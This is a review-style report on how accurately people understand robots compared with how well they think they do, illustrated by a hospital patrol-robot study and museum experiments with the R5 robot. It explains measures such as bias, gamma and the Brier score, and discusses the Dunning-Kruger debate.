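# How well people understand robots, and how well they think they do

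## What does it mean to understand a robot?

People who live or work near a robot form beliefs about what it is for, what it can do and what it will do next. Researchers in human-robot interaction study how accurate those beliefs are. They also ask people how well they think they understand the robot, and the answers do not always match how well they actually understand it. The difference matters to anyone who has to rely on a robot, work around it or step in when it goes wrong.

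*Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that patrolled a hospital rehabilitation unit, mostly for elderly patients, over five weeks. The nursing staff scheduled its rounds from room to room. When it detected a person lying on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open, every phone on the shift vibrated and sounded. The screen showed the room, the type of alert and a picture from the robot's camera. Whoever pressed "I handle it" stopped the alarm on all the other phones and took responsibility for checking.

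Whether a nurse understands the robot depends on what one asks her. She can learn to use that button correctly in a minute, yet may still have no idea how the robot detects a closed door. It searches for a path into the room and reports a closed door if it finds none. A trolley left across an open doorway could presumably set off the same alert, and a nurse who wrongly imagines that the robot looks for door handles could not explain why.

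### Mental models

Psychologists call the picture in her head a mental model. A mental model is a person's internal account of how a system works, which they use to explain and predict what the system does. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than events unfold, so that a person can act on the result in time. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts that Craik's standard example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of cranks and geared shafts that forecast the tides but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Philip Johnson-Laird, whose book *Mental Models* (1983) is the usual reference for the term, came to a similar idea independently by studying how people understand what they hear and read. He held that a model has, as far as possible, the same structure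 as the thing it represents.

Craik and Johnson-Laird set different standards for a good model, and the difference applies to robots too. Suppose a nurse predicts every door alert correctly from a wrong explanation of how the sensors work. Her model is good by Craik's standard, which requires only that it give the same outputs as the real system for the same inputs. It is faulty by a standard that requires matching structure, and her predictions will fail when the sensors behave differently from her explanation.

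In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman examined the models people actually have of the machines they use, including calculators, text editors and digital watches. He found these models incomplete and unstable. People forgot the details of systems they had not used for a while, confused similar devices, and had great trouble "running" a model in their heads to predict the result of an action. Experienced calculator users pressed the clear key several times before each problem, even on machines that needed no clearing. Norman thought this was sensible enough, because a rule that works on every calculator saves people from having to remember which ones need clearing.

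Some roboticists have tried to define understanding mathematically. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) measures it by the distance |P_R − P_R^H|, where P_R is the robot's model of its own intentions and P_R^H is the user's model of that model. A smaller distance means better understanding, and an explanation, on this view, is anything that reduces the distance. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, built a system based on a similar idea, which keeps a list of what each user has learned about a robot. To account for forgetting, its estimate of the chance that a user still knows an item falls exponentially with the time since the item last came up.

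The formula assumes that someone can measure its second term, but nobody can observe a user's mental model directly. Norman therefore distinguished the user's mental model from the researcher's reconstruction of it, which he called a model of a model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list interviews, thinking aloud, drawings, card sorting, comprehension scales and prediction tests as ways to make this reconstruction, and point out that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is. Two studies can therefore both report on "mental models" and have measured different things.

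### Four things a person may know

A single distance also does not show which part of a person's mental model is wrong. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report for the US National Research Council on what software users know, traced some of the confusion around the term "mental model" to authors who never made clear what was being modeled. For software, the report separated the task, the interface and the inner workings, but for a robot it is more useful to separate its objective, its capabilities and limits, its mechanism, and its next action.

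A robot's objective is what its designers built or trained its decisions to achieve, including the trade-offs it makes. The robot on the ward is clearly meant to find patients who may be in danger and alert the staff, but its trade-offs are less obvious. Any such alarm has to balance false alerts against missed falls, and a nurse can know what the robot is for without knowing how it balances the two.

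A robot's capabilities and limits are harder to see from successful use. The ward robot alerts staff to a standing patient or a closed door only in rooms where they have switched those alarms on, and it can check a room only when its round takes it there. A nurse who has answered fifty alerts without a mistake may still assume that a room with no alerts is fine, when nobody has switched its alarms on.

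The mechanism is how the robot gets from what it senses to what it does. Here it includes a laser scanner, a depth camera, a thermal camera and rules such as the one about the missing path. The next action is what the robot will do in a given situation. After a closed-door alert, it might wait by the door, continue its round, or stay out of that room until somebody has dealt with the alarm. A nurse who has watched a few of these alerts can predict which of these it will do without knowing about the sensors. An engineer who knows the door rule may still be unable to predict where the robot will go in the next ten minutes, because that depends on the rounds staff entered that morning.

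People want to know all of these things, but some more than others. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions that they would ask the robot. About an eighth of the questions concerned abilities, 4.3 per cent future actions and 2.7 per cent technical details. Only 16 questions were explicitly about the robot's goal, perhaps because the goal is obvious when a robot is, say, folding a shirt. People mostly asked about the task they were watching. But when they rated how much each question mattered, they gave the highest ratings to questions about what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it made sure of doing the task correctly, which made up only about 6 per cent of the total.

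The National Research Council report left a system's purpose out of its definition of a mental model because that information "seems shallow and unhelpful" to someone trying to perform a task. This definition is reasonable for a word processor, whose user supplies the purpose, but works poorly for a robot that makes its own choices. Someone who knows what the robot is trying to achieve can often guess its next action without understanding its mechanism, but will guess wrong if they have the objective slightly wrong.

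### Objective and subjective understanding

Objective understanding is how accurate a person's mental model is, judged by answers or predictions that can be marked right or wrong. Subjective understanding is how well the person says they understand, usually on a rating scale. Gebellí and colleagues collected both from the ward staff. One question asked how the robot detects closed doors and offered five answers, including the missing path and the unseen handle. Directly below it, staff rated how sure they were of their answer from 1 to 7. The answer counts towards objective understanding and the rating towards subjective understanding.

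The word "objective" has two senses here. In "the robot's objective" it is a noun meaning a goal. In "objective understanding" it is an adjective meaning that we can check the understanding against the facts. A person can have a poor objective understanding of a robot's objective but an excellent objective understanding of its alarm button. Checking someone's understanding still takes judgement, because somebody has to choose the questions and decide which answers are right.

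The understanding gap is the difference between subjective and objective understanding, and both must concern the same thing. Suppose a nurse says that she understands the robot very well, thinking of the alarms and the button, and then fails the question about doors. She has not necessarily misjudged herself, because the researcher tested something other than what she rated. For a fair comparison, the researcher should ask her how well she understands the robot's door detection, and then test that.

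People can either overestimate or underestimate how well they understand a machine. Overconfidence gets most of the attention, and the ward study found that felt understanding could rise while accuracy stayed the same. But Norman found that calculator users often doubted knowledge that was complete and correct. One woman wrote partial results on paper instead of storing them in the calculator's memory, for fear of wiping them with the wrong key. That kind of doubt wastes time and effort, and it can leave a useful feature unused.

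### When a partial model is good enough

Still, a nurse doesn't need to know everything about the robot. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, a conceptual paper on what explanations of AI systems should achieve, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) assume that understanding is always incomplete. They distinguish "enabledness", or knowing how to do something, from "comprehension", or knowing that something is the case, and each can be shallow or deep. They argue that a person often needs only a single action or a simple fact, and that a long explanation is then a nuisance. The nurse with her button has shallow enabledness, which is enough for most alerts.

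People can use a system while understanding very little of it. The National Research Council report mentions users of a university computer system who printed their files by typing two memorized lines of near-nonsense, changing only the file name. Such recipes cover only the cases they were written for. A person with a working model of the system can try out an action mentally before taking it, and so can deal with a new case. UC Irvine's *Mental models* course notes make a similar distinction: a model of what a system does suits everyday use, but dealing with a breakdown requires a model of how the system is put together, which people seldom acquire from use alone.

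Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) propose in *Improving Robot Transparency* that a person's model of a robot does not have to be entirely accurate, so long as it predicts well enough to guide what the person does. Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on the task. The same model may serve a nurse who answers alarms but fail a nurse who is deciding whether the robot's rounds can replace her own checks at night. The second nurse needs to know what the robot misses, and she learns very little about that from answering alarms.

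Wortham and colleagues add that the model should ideally include an accurate estimate of how inaccurate it might be. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the literature, likewise counts a grasp of the system's limits and boundary conditions as part of a good mental model. A nurse who realizes that she doesn't know how the robot detects doors can press the button for further explanation or walk over and look, but if she doesn't realize it, she will act on whatever she imagines. Sanchez and colleagues give an example from software, where programmers use a file called .gitignore to list the files that their version-control system should ignore. A programmer who knows an AI coding agent very well in other respects may still wrongly believe that it cannot read the listed files, and so may send confidential data to an outside company without noticing.

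A person's sense of the limits of their mental model of a robot is a form of subjective understanding. People use it to decide when to ask and when to check, and perhaps also how far to trust the robot. Employers and researchers rely on it too, because asking people whether they understand takes seconds, while testing them requires prepared questions and a reliable set of answers. Some studies have used self-ratings instead of a test. The question for the rest of this report is therefore when a person's claim to understand a robot is good evidence that they do.

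A person's report that they understand is evidence only if people who understand give it more often than people who do not. If nine in ten of the staff who can answer the door question say they are sure of their answer, and nine in ten of those who cannot answer it say the same, the statement carries no information, even when it is sincere. If only three in ten of the second group say it, hearing "I am sure" triples the odds that the speaker is right, which would raise a 50% chance to 75%. Those three in ten are still overconfident, so finding that people overrate their understanding does not by itself show that their ratings are worthless.

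## How can felt and actual understanding be measured?

To find out whether a nurse understands a robot as well as she thinks she does, researchers need to test what she knows about it and ask her how well she understands it. There are several ways to do each, and the choice of methods can determine whether researchers find a gap between felt and actual understanding.

### Tests of actual understanding

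A knowledge question is one whose answer a researcher can check against how the system works or behaves. It is easiest to mark when participants choose from a list of answers, like the hospital study's five accounts of how the robot detects a closed door. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) used the same format in an online survey about a robot's signals. Participants picked the meaning of a message from six options, including that the robot was about to turn, that an error had occurred, and that the robot had communicated nothing.

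Multiple-choice questions take seconds to answer, and any two markers will agree on the score. But the list of answers helps people, so a nurse who has never wondered about the doors may still recognize the missing path as the most sensible of the five. Another nurse may hold a wrong belief that the researchers didn't think of, and she has to tick something else. The wrong options therefore need as much care as the right one, and each should be something a person might believe, like the unseen door handle.

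Researchers can find beliefs they did not expect by asking people to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, but they then have to score the answers. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, an influential guide to testing whether explanations of AI systems work, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) suggest breaking an expert's explanation into small parts and counting how many of them appear in the user's. Their expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. One proposition is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. The percentage of these parts that a user also mentions gives an idea of how complete the user's mental model is.

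For the ward robot, the expert's account might have three propositions: the robot looks for a path into the room, it reports a closed door if it finds none, and a trolley in the doorway can cause the same report. A nurse who writes that the robot "can't get in" has perhaps stated one of the three, and two markers could disagree even about that. Counting propositions also favours people who write a lot, and it misses false statements unless the marker counts those separately. Writing an explanation can improve a person's understanding, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, so the test may change what it measures.

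A person can also show understanding by working out what a system will do. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) compare such tests for learned agents, which are programs that learn their behaviour from rewards. Their example is a small computer game on a grid, in which the agent controls a soldier, a villager farms the land, and skeletons try to kill everyone else. The table gives an item for each test, with the main strength and weakness they identify.

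| Test | Example item | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What will the soldier do next: move north, south, east or west, or attack? | Suits any environment, and the answer is easy to check | People may guess it, and one move reveals little about a long plan |
| Goal identification | What is the soldier's goal: to protect the villager, only to kill skeletons, or to die as soon as possible? | Still works when the environment varies, and is easy to mark | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
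| Sub-goal identification | What is the soldier trying to do now: cross the nearest bridge, kill the skeleton in front of it, or reach the skeletons' cave? | Explains more of a long stretch of behaviour | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual question | Which change would make the soldier act differently: removing the nearest skeleton, removing the farther bridge, or moving the villager? | Suits any environment, and the answer is easy to check | Finding the smallest change that would do it takes a lot of computing |

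In forward simulation, a person predicts what the system will do in a given situation, and the researcher runs the program to get the right answer. Getting the answer is harder with a physical robot because its surroundings always vary slightly, but a researcher can film it and stop the video before the robot acts.

A prediction test can overstate understanding if its situations are poorly chosen. Suppose the ward robot carries on with its round after nineteen events out of twenty. Someone who always predicts this will score 95 per cent without understanding the robot. Hoffman and colleagues therefore want researchers to have a clear reason for choosing their test cases. They also want people to explain each prediction, since a prediction can be right for the wrong reason.

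Goal identification directly tests whether people understand an agent's objective. Researchers write several reward functions, which are formulas that score outcomes, and train one agent on each. They then show a participant one of the agents and a list of the goals in plain words, and ask which goal it was trained on. The researchers know the right answer because they wrote the formula. For a robot on the market, perhaps nobody has written the objective down so exactly.

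The test is harder when the goals are more similar. Anyone who sees the soldier defend itself can rule out that it wants to die, but telling whether it wants to protect the villager or kill skeletons takes more thought. A test for the ward robot would need options with different trade-offs, such as finding every fall but sending many false alarms, or missing a few falls so that the phones get fewer alerts.

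An agent's sub-goals lie between its next move and its final goal. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label situations by hand. A participant can then lose marks for disagreeing with the person who wrote the labels.

Counterfactual questions are about what would have to be different for the system to act differently. In the game, if the villager were three tiles nearer to the soldier, the soldier would have time to attack the closest skeleton. On the ward, a researcher could describe a closed-door alert from a room whose door was open, and ask whether switching on the light, moving a trolley or helping the patient back to bed would have prevented it. A nurse can answer this without technical vocabulary, and the right answer shows that she understands the rule about the path.

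All of these tests fail if the explanation has already shown participants the answer, because they would only measure whether people had read it. An explanation that states the agent's next action gives away the answer in forward simulation, and one that describes a counterfactual may answer the counterfactual question.

Researchers can measure how well people work with the robot instead of asking them questions, but good performance doesn't necessarily show understanding. Gyevnar and Towers include task scores in their comparison, but note that people can do well without an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Berry and Broadbent, in which people could control a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. They also cite a 2002 study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting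 its behavior. They therefore recommend using more than one method. If a study's only test is drawing a diagram, a poor result may reflect poor drawing rather than poor understanding.

### Ways of asking people how well they understand

The shortest self-report is one yes/no question, such as "Do you understand what the robot is trying to do?" Answering takes a couple of seconds, which suits a busy hospital ward. But the question doesn't distinguish a nurse who is only fairly sure from one who is certain, because both will say yes.

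Rating scales can measure how well people feel they understand a robot. In *CoRI* (2025), a study of robots that move towards a person's body, 16 participants rated statements such as "I understood what the robot was going to do." *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) had people rate whether they had enough information to assess a robot's ability to perform a task. That rating concerns the limits of what a person knows, so it is closer to the judgement they need when deciding whether to check on a robot. Still, a single rating cannot show which questions about the robot the person would get wrong.

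Researchers can find that out by asking participants how confident they are after every answer. The survey about robot signals came close to this, because participants also rated how difficult each message was to understand. Such ratings take time and may affect the answers. Double (2025) notes in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* that asking people how confident they are has changed their performance in other experiments, though Double's own study found no sign of it.

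Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a longer questionnaire that measures how far users feel they understand a system. Users rate an explanation on whether they understand it, whether it has enough detail and seems complete, and several similar points. Hoffman and colleagues tested the scale on eight volunteers, who rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30. The difference was large but only marginally significant, and the sample was very small. Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers often apply Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without a grounding in survey design.

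In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) developed a scale called TOROS with 1,223 participants in English, German and Italian. They argue that a single question such as "Is the robot predictable?" gives unreliable data and cannot cover everything people mean by transparency. They began with 64 statements and kept 26, which people rate from 1 to 7. Some statements describe a lack of transparency, such as "It is difficult for me to tell what the robot will do next", to counter people's tendency to agree with every statement.

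The 26 statements fall into three groups, called illegibility, explainability and predictability. The researchers had expected a fourth group, about understanding how the robot functions as a whole, but people answered those statements much as they answered the ones about what the robot was doing. It seems that people who feel they can follow a robot's actions also tend to feel they know how it works. Scores on the scale changed when the researchers made the robot more or less transparent, and they rose and fell with ratings of trust and acceptance. These results don't show whether people who find a robot clear understand it correctly.

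A questionnaire can meet the usual statistical standards and still not track the ability it is meant to measure. Double wrote eight statements on how well people monitor their own performance, such as "I know when I am performing well," and people answered them consistently. About four weeks earlier, the same 179 people had judged which of two boxes held more dots and rated their confidence each time. Of these, 87 had also rated their answers to a set of reasoning puzzles.

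People who claimed to monitor themselves well were slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with correlations of −0.15 for the dots and −0.23 for the puzzles. More refined measures, which Double could calculate only for the dots, showed no relation. An earlier review of 23 studies had found a small positive correlation of 0.22 between questionnaires about thinking skills and measures taken during a task, so the negative result may not be general. Double also admits that the statements were about people's general habits, while the tasks were very specific, so someone could judge her own nursing well but her answers about the dots poorly.

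### Bias, resolution and the Brier score

When people give their confidence in each answer as a probability, researchers can compare these probabilities with the results to check whether people are too confident overall and whether they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

Suppose Ann and Ben each answer ten questions about a robot. Each is 0.9 confident in six answers and 0.5 confident in the other four, and each gets five of the ten right.

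| | Right when 0.9 sure | Right when 0.5 sure | Bias | Gamma | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | +0.24 | 0 | 0.346 |
| Ben | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | +0.24 | 1 | 0.186 |

Bias is mean confidence minus accuracy. Ann's mean confidence is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.74, and her accuracy is 0.5, so her bias is +0.24. Ben's numbers are the same. If a researcher had asked each of them only for an overall rating, they would have looked equally overconfident.

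But Ben's confidence is far more useful than Ann's. If a supervisor rechecks the four answers Ben was least sure of, she finds four of his five mistakes. If she rechecks the four Ann was least sure of, she finds two of Ann's five, as many as she could expect from picking four answers at random. Ben said 0.9 for all five of his right answers and only one of his five wrong ones, so a 0.9 from him multiplies the odds that he is right by five, while a 0.9 from Ann doesn't change the odds that she is right.

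Resolution is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of it is gamma. To calculate it, take every pair of one right and one wrong answer that differ in confidence. Count the pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence (C) and those in which the wrong answer did (D). Then

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

Ann has three right answers at 0.9 confidence and two wrong ones at 0.5, which makes six pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. She also has three wrong answers at 0.9 and two right ones at 0.5, which makes six pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher confidence, so her gamma is 0. In all 20 of Ben's pairs (5 × 4), the right answer has the higher confidence, so his gamma is 1.

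Ben's perfect gamma overstates how well he judges his own answers. He was 0.9 sure of one wrong answer, but it doesn't affect gamma because the formula leaves out ties. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide to measuring how well people judge their own performance, add that gamma can shift with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. They prefer measures such as the area under a curve that plots, for each level of confidence, the share of right answers at or above that level against the share of wrong ones. The area is 0.5 if a person's confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 if it separates right from wrong perfectly. Ann gets 0.5 and Ben 0.9.

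The Brier score combines both aspects in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the total, a wrong one at 0.9 adds 0.81, and any answer at 0.5 adds 0.25. Ann's total is 3 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.25 = 3.46, so her score is 0.346. Ben's total is 5 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.86, so his is 0.186. Ann would have scored better, at 0.25, if she had given a confidence of 0.5 every time.

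Fleming and Lau show how to split the Brier score into three parts: the uncertainty of the results, plus the calibration error, minus resolution. The calibration error is the average squared difference between how confident people are and how often they are right at each level of confidence. Ann's score is 0.25 + 0.096 − 0, and Ben's is 0.25 + 0.103 − 0.167. Ben's calibration is slightly worse than Ann's because none of the answers he gave an even chance were right. His score is better entirely because of his resolution.

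Resolution also depends on how much a person knows. Someone who guesses every answer cannot tell which ones are right, because any right answers are luck. So a new nurse may show poorer resolution than the engineer who built the robot without being any worse at judging her own knowledge. Fleming and Lau recommend dividing a person's resolution by the best possible resolution at their level of performance. A result of 0.7 means that 30 per cent of the evidence behind the answers is missing from the confidence ratings. The method needs many two-option questions of equal difficulty. Double's participants judged 108 pairs of boxes, but it would be hard to write that many equally difficult questions about a robot.

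### Pitfalls in comparing the two

Ann and Ben gave probabilities, but most robot questionnaires use ratings, and a rating of 6 out of 7 is not a probability. A researcher could rescale 1 to 7 to run from 0 to 1, which would make a 6 equal to 0.83. A nurse who always answers 6 and is right 60 per cent of the time would then appear overconfident by 23 points, but only because the researcher converted her rating into a probability she never gave. The middle of the scale is also ambiguous, because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues accept, a 4 can come from a person with no strong view or from one with strong views in both directions.

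Ratings are still useful for resolution, which depends only on their order. They can also show change, as when the hospital staff grew surer without becoming more accurate. A simple way to measure bias is to ask people how many questions they think they got right. *Choosing Complexity* (2026) did this with a reasoning test marked out of 11 and subtracted the real score from the guess. The differences were spread roughly evenly around zero, and most people were within two points. So people do not always overrate themselves, at least on a test they have just taken.

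The score expected from guessing depends on the number of answer options. Someone who knows nothing about the robot will average five out of ten on questions with two options and two out of ten on questions with five. Ann's score of five is average for guessing if her questions had two options, but if they had five, she probably knew something. The right confidence for a pure guess is likewise 0.5 with two options and 0.2 with five, so participants need to know the number of options before they can give a sensible probability.

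Short tests are also unreliable. A person who would get exactly half of all possible questions right will score three or less, or seven or more, on about a third of ten-question tests, purely because of which questions came up. Ben's gamma of 1 is also unreliable, because it depends on his missing all four of the answers he was unsure about. If he was guessing between two options each time, he would miss all four once in sixteen tries.

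Chance in short tests also underlies a long dispute about people with low scores. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves the most. They suggested that people need the same skills to do a task well as to recognize when they have done it badly. If this holds for robots, the nurses who know least about the robot would also be the least likely to notice how little they know. According to *Less-Intelligent and Unaware*, the original study reached its result by dividing people into four groups by test score and comparing each group's average score with its average self-estimate.

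That method can produce the pattern even when nobody lacks insight. Suppose everyone knows half the facts about a robot and correctly expects to get five questions out of ten. About 17 per cent of them will, by bad luck, score three or less. They will average 2.6, so they will seem to have overestimated themselves by 2.4 points. The luckiest 17 per cent will seem to have underestimated themselves by the same amount. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because people chosen for an extreme score have usually had good or bad luck that their self-estimates do not include.

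The usual remedy is to sort people by their scores on one set of questions and measure their overconfidence on another. *Skill and self-knowledge* did this and found that less skilled people still misjudged their scores more. But differences in performance accounted for nearly all of this pattern, while differences in how well people judged themselves had almost no effect on it or slightly reduced it.

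Other critics have different explanations. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, point to the limits of the scale, since a person who scores close to zero has little room to underestimate their score. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) also found that the least able people were the most overconfident, but attributes this to a general tendency to be overconfident on hard tasks, because the same task is harder for less able people.

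*Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* defends the effect, citing two of Kruger and Dunning's own experiments and later research as evidence against the regression account. The dispute is mostly about why low scorers tend to overestimate their scores. A simple comparison of groups cannot show that they lack a special ability to judge themselves. Fleming and Lau add that people who perform worse should be expected to give noisier ratings. They recommend collecting a confidence rating for every answer, which lets researchers test whether less skilled people are worse judges of themselves than their performance would predict.

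A gap can also appear because the rating and the test cover different things, such as when a nurse rates her understanding of the alarm button but the researcher tests her on doors. Buschmeier and colleagues give the example of an English learner who can put any sentence into the present progressive but does not know when to use it. She might reasonably say she understands the tense, then fail a test on when to use it.

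### What self-reports are good for

Self-reports are still useful because how people feel about a robot matters in itself, and test scores don't measure it. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) treats users' satisfaction, mental models and performance as separate results of an explanation, each with its own measures. A nurse who would pass any test about a robot may still find it baffling and not use it. A patient with a robot arm moving towards his face wants to feel that he knows what it will do next. If he doesn't feel that, the designers have a problem even if he can predict every movement.

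Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to do much more testing, but they would keep self-reports as evidence of what people prefer and whether they are likely to adopt a system. They also want researchers to check whether the ratings agree with the test results, because people with strong but wrong beliefs about an agent may be worse off than people who received no explanation. Satisfaction ratings are not a substitute for a test, since liking an explanation does not show that people learned from it.

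### A sound design

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its nurses understand the patrol robot well enough to rely on it at night. The researchers should begin with what a nurse has to decide, which is when to check a room herself. They should therefore ask more questions about what the robot misses and where it does not look than about its sensors. Each nurse should rate how well she knows these things before the test, because answering the questions may change how she feels about her knowledge.

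The test should mix multiple-choice questions with predictions from video, and include many unusual situations so that nobody can score well by assuming the robot will carry on as normal. The nurses give a probability with every answer and explain a few of their predictions in writing. Two people who do not know the nurses' ratings mark the explanations separately. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* recommends interviews after prediction tasks, which would help show which wrong beliefs led to the wrong answers.

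The researchers also need a comparison group. Gyevnar and Towers advise including people who receive no explanation, to check whether they score close to chance. On the ward, these could be nurses from another hospital who have never seen the robot. If they do nearly as well as the regular staff, the answers are too easy to guess.

A forty-question test would have half the chance error of a ten-question test, but that is a lot to ask of nurses at the end of a shift. If the hospital only wants to know whether its nurses are overconfident on average, ten questions each may be enough, because chance errors largely cancel out across a large staff. If it wants to know which nurses it can rely on when they say they are sure, it needs the longer test, perhaps spread over several days. The results should then include the number of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence, so that anyone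 can work out how far to trust a nurse's confidence.

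## What happens when people who say they understand a robot are tested?

Two studies of real robots asked people how well they understood the robot and also tested what they knew. Wortham and colleagues questioned strangers who had watched a small robot for a few minutes. In one of their experiments, a display of the robot's decisions greatly improved people's knowledge of the robot but barely raised the share who said they understood it. Gebellí and colleagues questioned the nursing staff on a rehabilitation ward repeatedly over five weeks. The staff became more confident about features of the robot that they had not had a chance to learn about.

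### A robot that looks for people

Wortham and colleagues used R5, a cheap robot on tracks with a moving head that scans for obstacles and a sensor that detects body heat. It is meant to search a space for humans, as a robot might after a building collapses. Six "drives" control it. Each drive is a possible goal with a priority and a condition that triggers it, and a higher-priority drive can interrupt one that is already running. The table lists them from highest to lowest priority, although Sleep starts with a very low priority that rises over time.

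| Drive | When it starts | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Enough time has passed and an obstacle is close by, so that the robot won't be a trip hazard | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example because the robot is jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but its head isn't scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
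| Detect Human | The heat sensor picks up a possible person, an obstacle is near, and the robot has moved far enough since it last found someone | Moves and flashes coloured lights to get the person to walk around in front of it, which confirms the detection |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors detect a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns away |
| Roam | Any time the robot is not asleep | Drives around, steering past obstacles |

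R5 sends a record of its decisions over WiFi as it makes them. A program called ABOD3 shows R5's drives as labelled boxes on a screen and highlights each one when it becomes active. Someone watching the screen sees the "Detect Human" box light up as the robot starts flashing its lights. The researchers did not explain the display to the people who saw it.

For the first experiment, they filmed R5 for about five minutes in a pen, where it encountered various objects and a researcher. They emailed the film to 45 people, of whom 22 saw only the robot and 23 also saw the display. They had matched the two groups, mainly on gender and number of programmers.

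Everyone was then asked whether they understood what the robot was trying to do, and answered yes or no. They also wrote in their own words what its task was, why its lights flashed and what the person in the film was doing. One researcher, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, for a total out of six. The researchers left out a fourth question, about why the robot stopped every so often, because it proved ambiguous.

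The second experiment took place in a science museum in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched R5 in person, usually for at least three minutes, and filled in much the same questionnaire on paper. A large monitor stood at the front of the pen. The researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others.

| | Video, no display | Video with display | Museum, no display | Museum with display |
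|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Said they understood the objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Average accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |

In both experiments, the display raised accuracy by about one and a half points, a large effect of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. On video, however, 17 of the 23 people who saw the display said they understood the objective, compared with 15 of the 22 who did not see it. If the researchers had asked only that question, they would have concluded that the display made no difference. In the museum, they would have reached the right conclusion from the same question, because the share who said yes rose from half to almost nine in ten.

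Accuracy was nearly the same in the two settings, but people differed in how readily they claimed to understand the robot. Without the display, more of the video viewers than of the museum visitors said they understood it, though they scored no better. Wortham and colleagues suggest that seeing the robot in person might make its objective more confusing without the display and clearer with it, but they say this needs further study.

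The difference between a rise of 6 percentage points on video and 39 in the museum might also be chance. With groups this small, the result on video is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 30. If the display had the same effect on people's claims in both settings, a difference this large would occur in about one in 17 pairs of experiments. Another yes-or-no question, whether the robot was "thinking", showed the opposite pattern, with the display raising the share who said yes from 36 to 65 per cent on video but only from 46 to 56 per cent in the museum. I would not read much into either contrast without a larger study.

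### How much a "yes" was worth

Wortham and colleagues do not report a comparison of each person's claim with that person's score, so we cannot tell whether the people who said yes were the ones who knew the answers. But the group averages limit how well those people could have scored on average. The 22 people who saw the video without the display scored about 41 points in total. Even if the seven who said no had all scored zero, the 15 who said yes would have averaged only 2.7 out of 6. The same calculation for the museum gives at most 3.8 without the display and 4.0 with it.

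These limits assume that self-reports did the best possible job of separating people who understood the robot from people who didn't. The averages would fit equally well if people who said yes scored the same as people who said no, in which case a yes told us nothing about how well someone understood the robot.

The gap between the 68 per cent who said yes and the average score of 31 per cent does not measure overconfidence, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of marks. The figures also cover different topics, since people said whether they understood the robot's objective, while two of the three scored questions were about its lights and the person in the pen. Someone who wrote that R5 was looking for humans, but did not know why its lights flashed, would have been right to say yes and would still have lost marks. A separate score for the question about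 the robot's task would allow a fairer comparison, but the published results give only the total.

The display may also have given away some of the answers. Its labels were legible, and anyone who read "Detect Human" knew much of what the robot was doing and why its lights flashed. Museum visitors could keep watching the robot while they filled in the form. Part of the gain may therefore come from reading labels, which helps passers-by but doesn't show that they could predict what R5 would do next.

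Still, people did not simply copy from the screen. The display highlighted Sleep whenever the robot stood still with its lights out, yet only one of the 23 video viewers who saw this said the robot stopped because it was sleeping. The researchers reworded the question for the museum to mention the lights going out, and six people there got it right.

Some people who saw the display still had quite wrong ideas about the robot. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an earlier account of the video experiment, quotes four of them, all with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. One thought R5 was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture.

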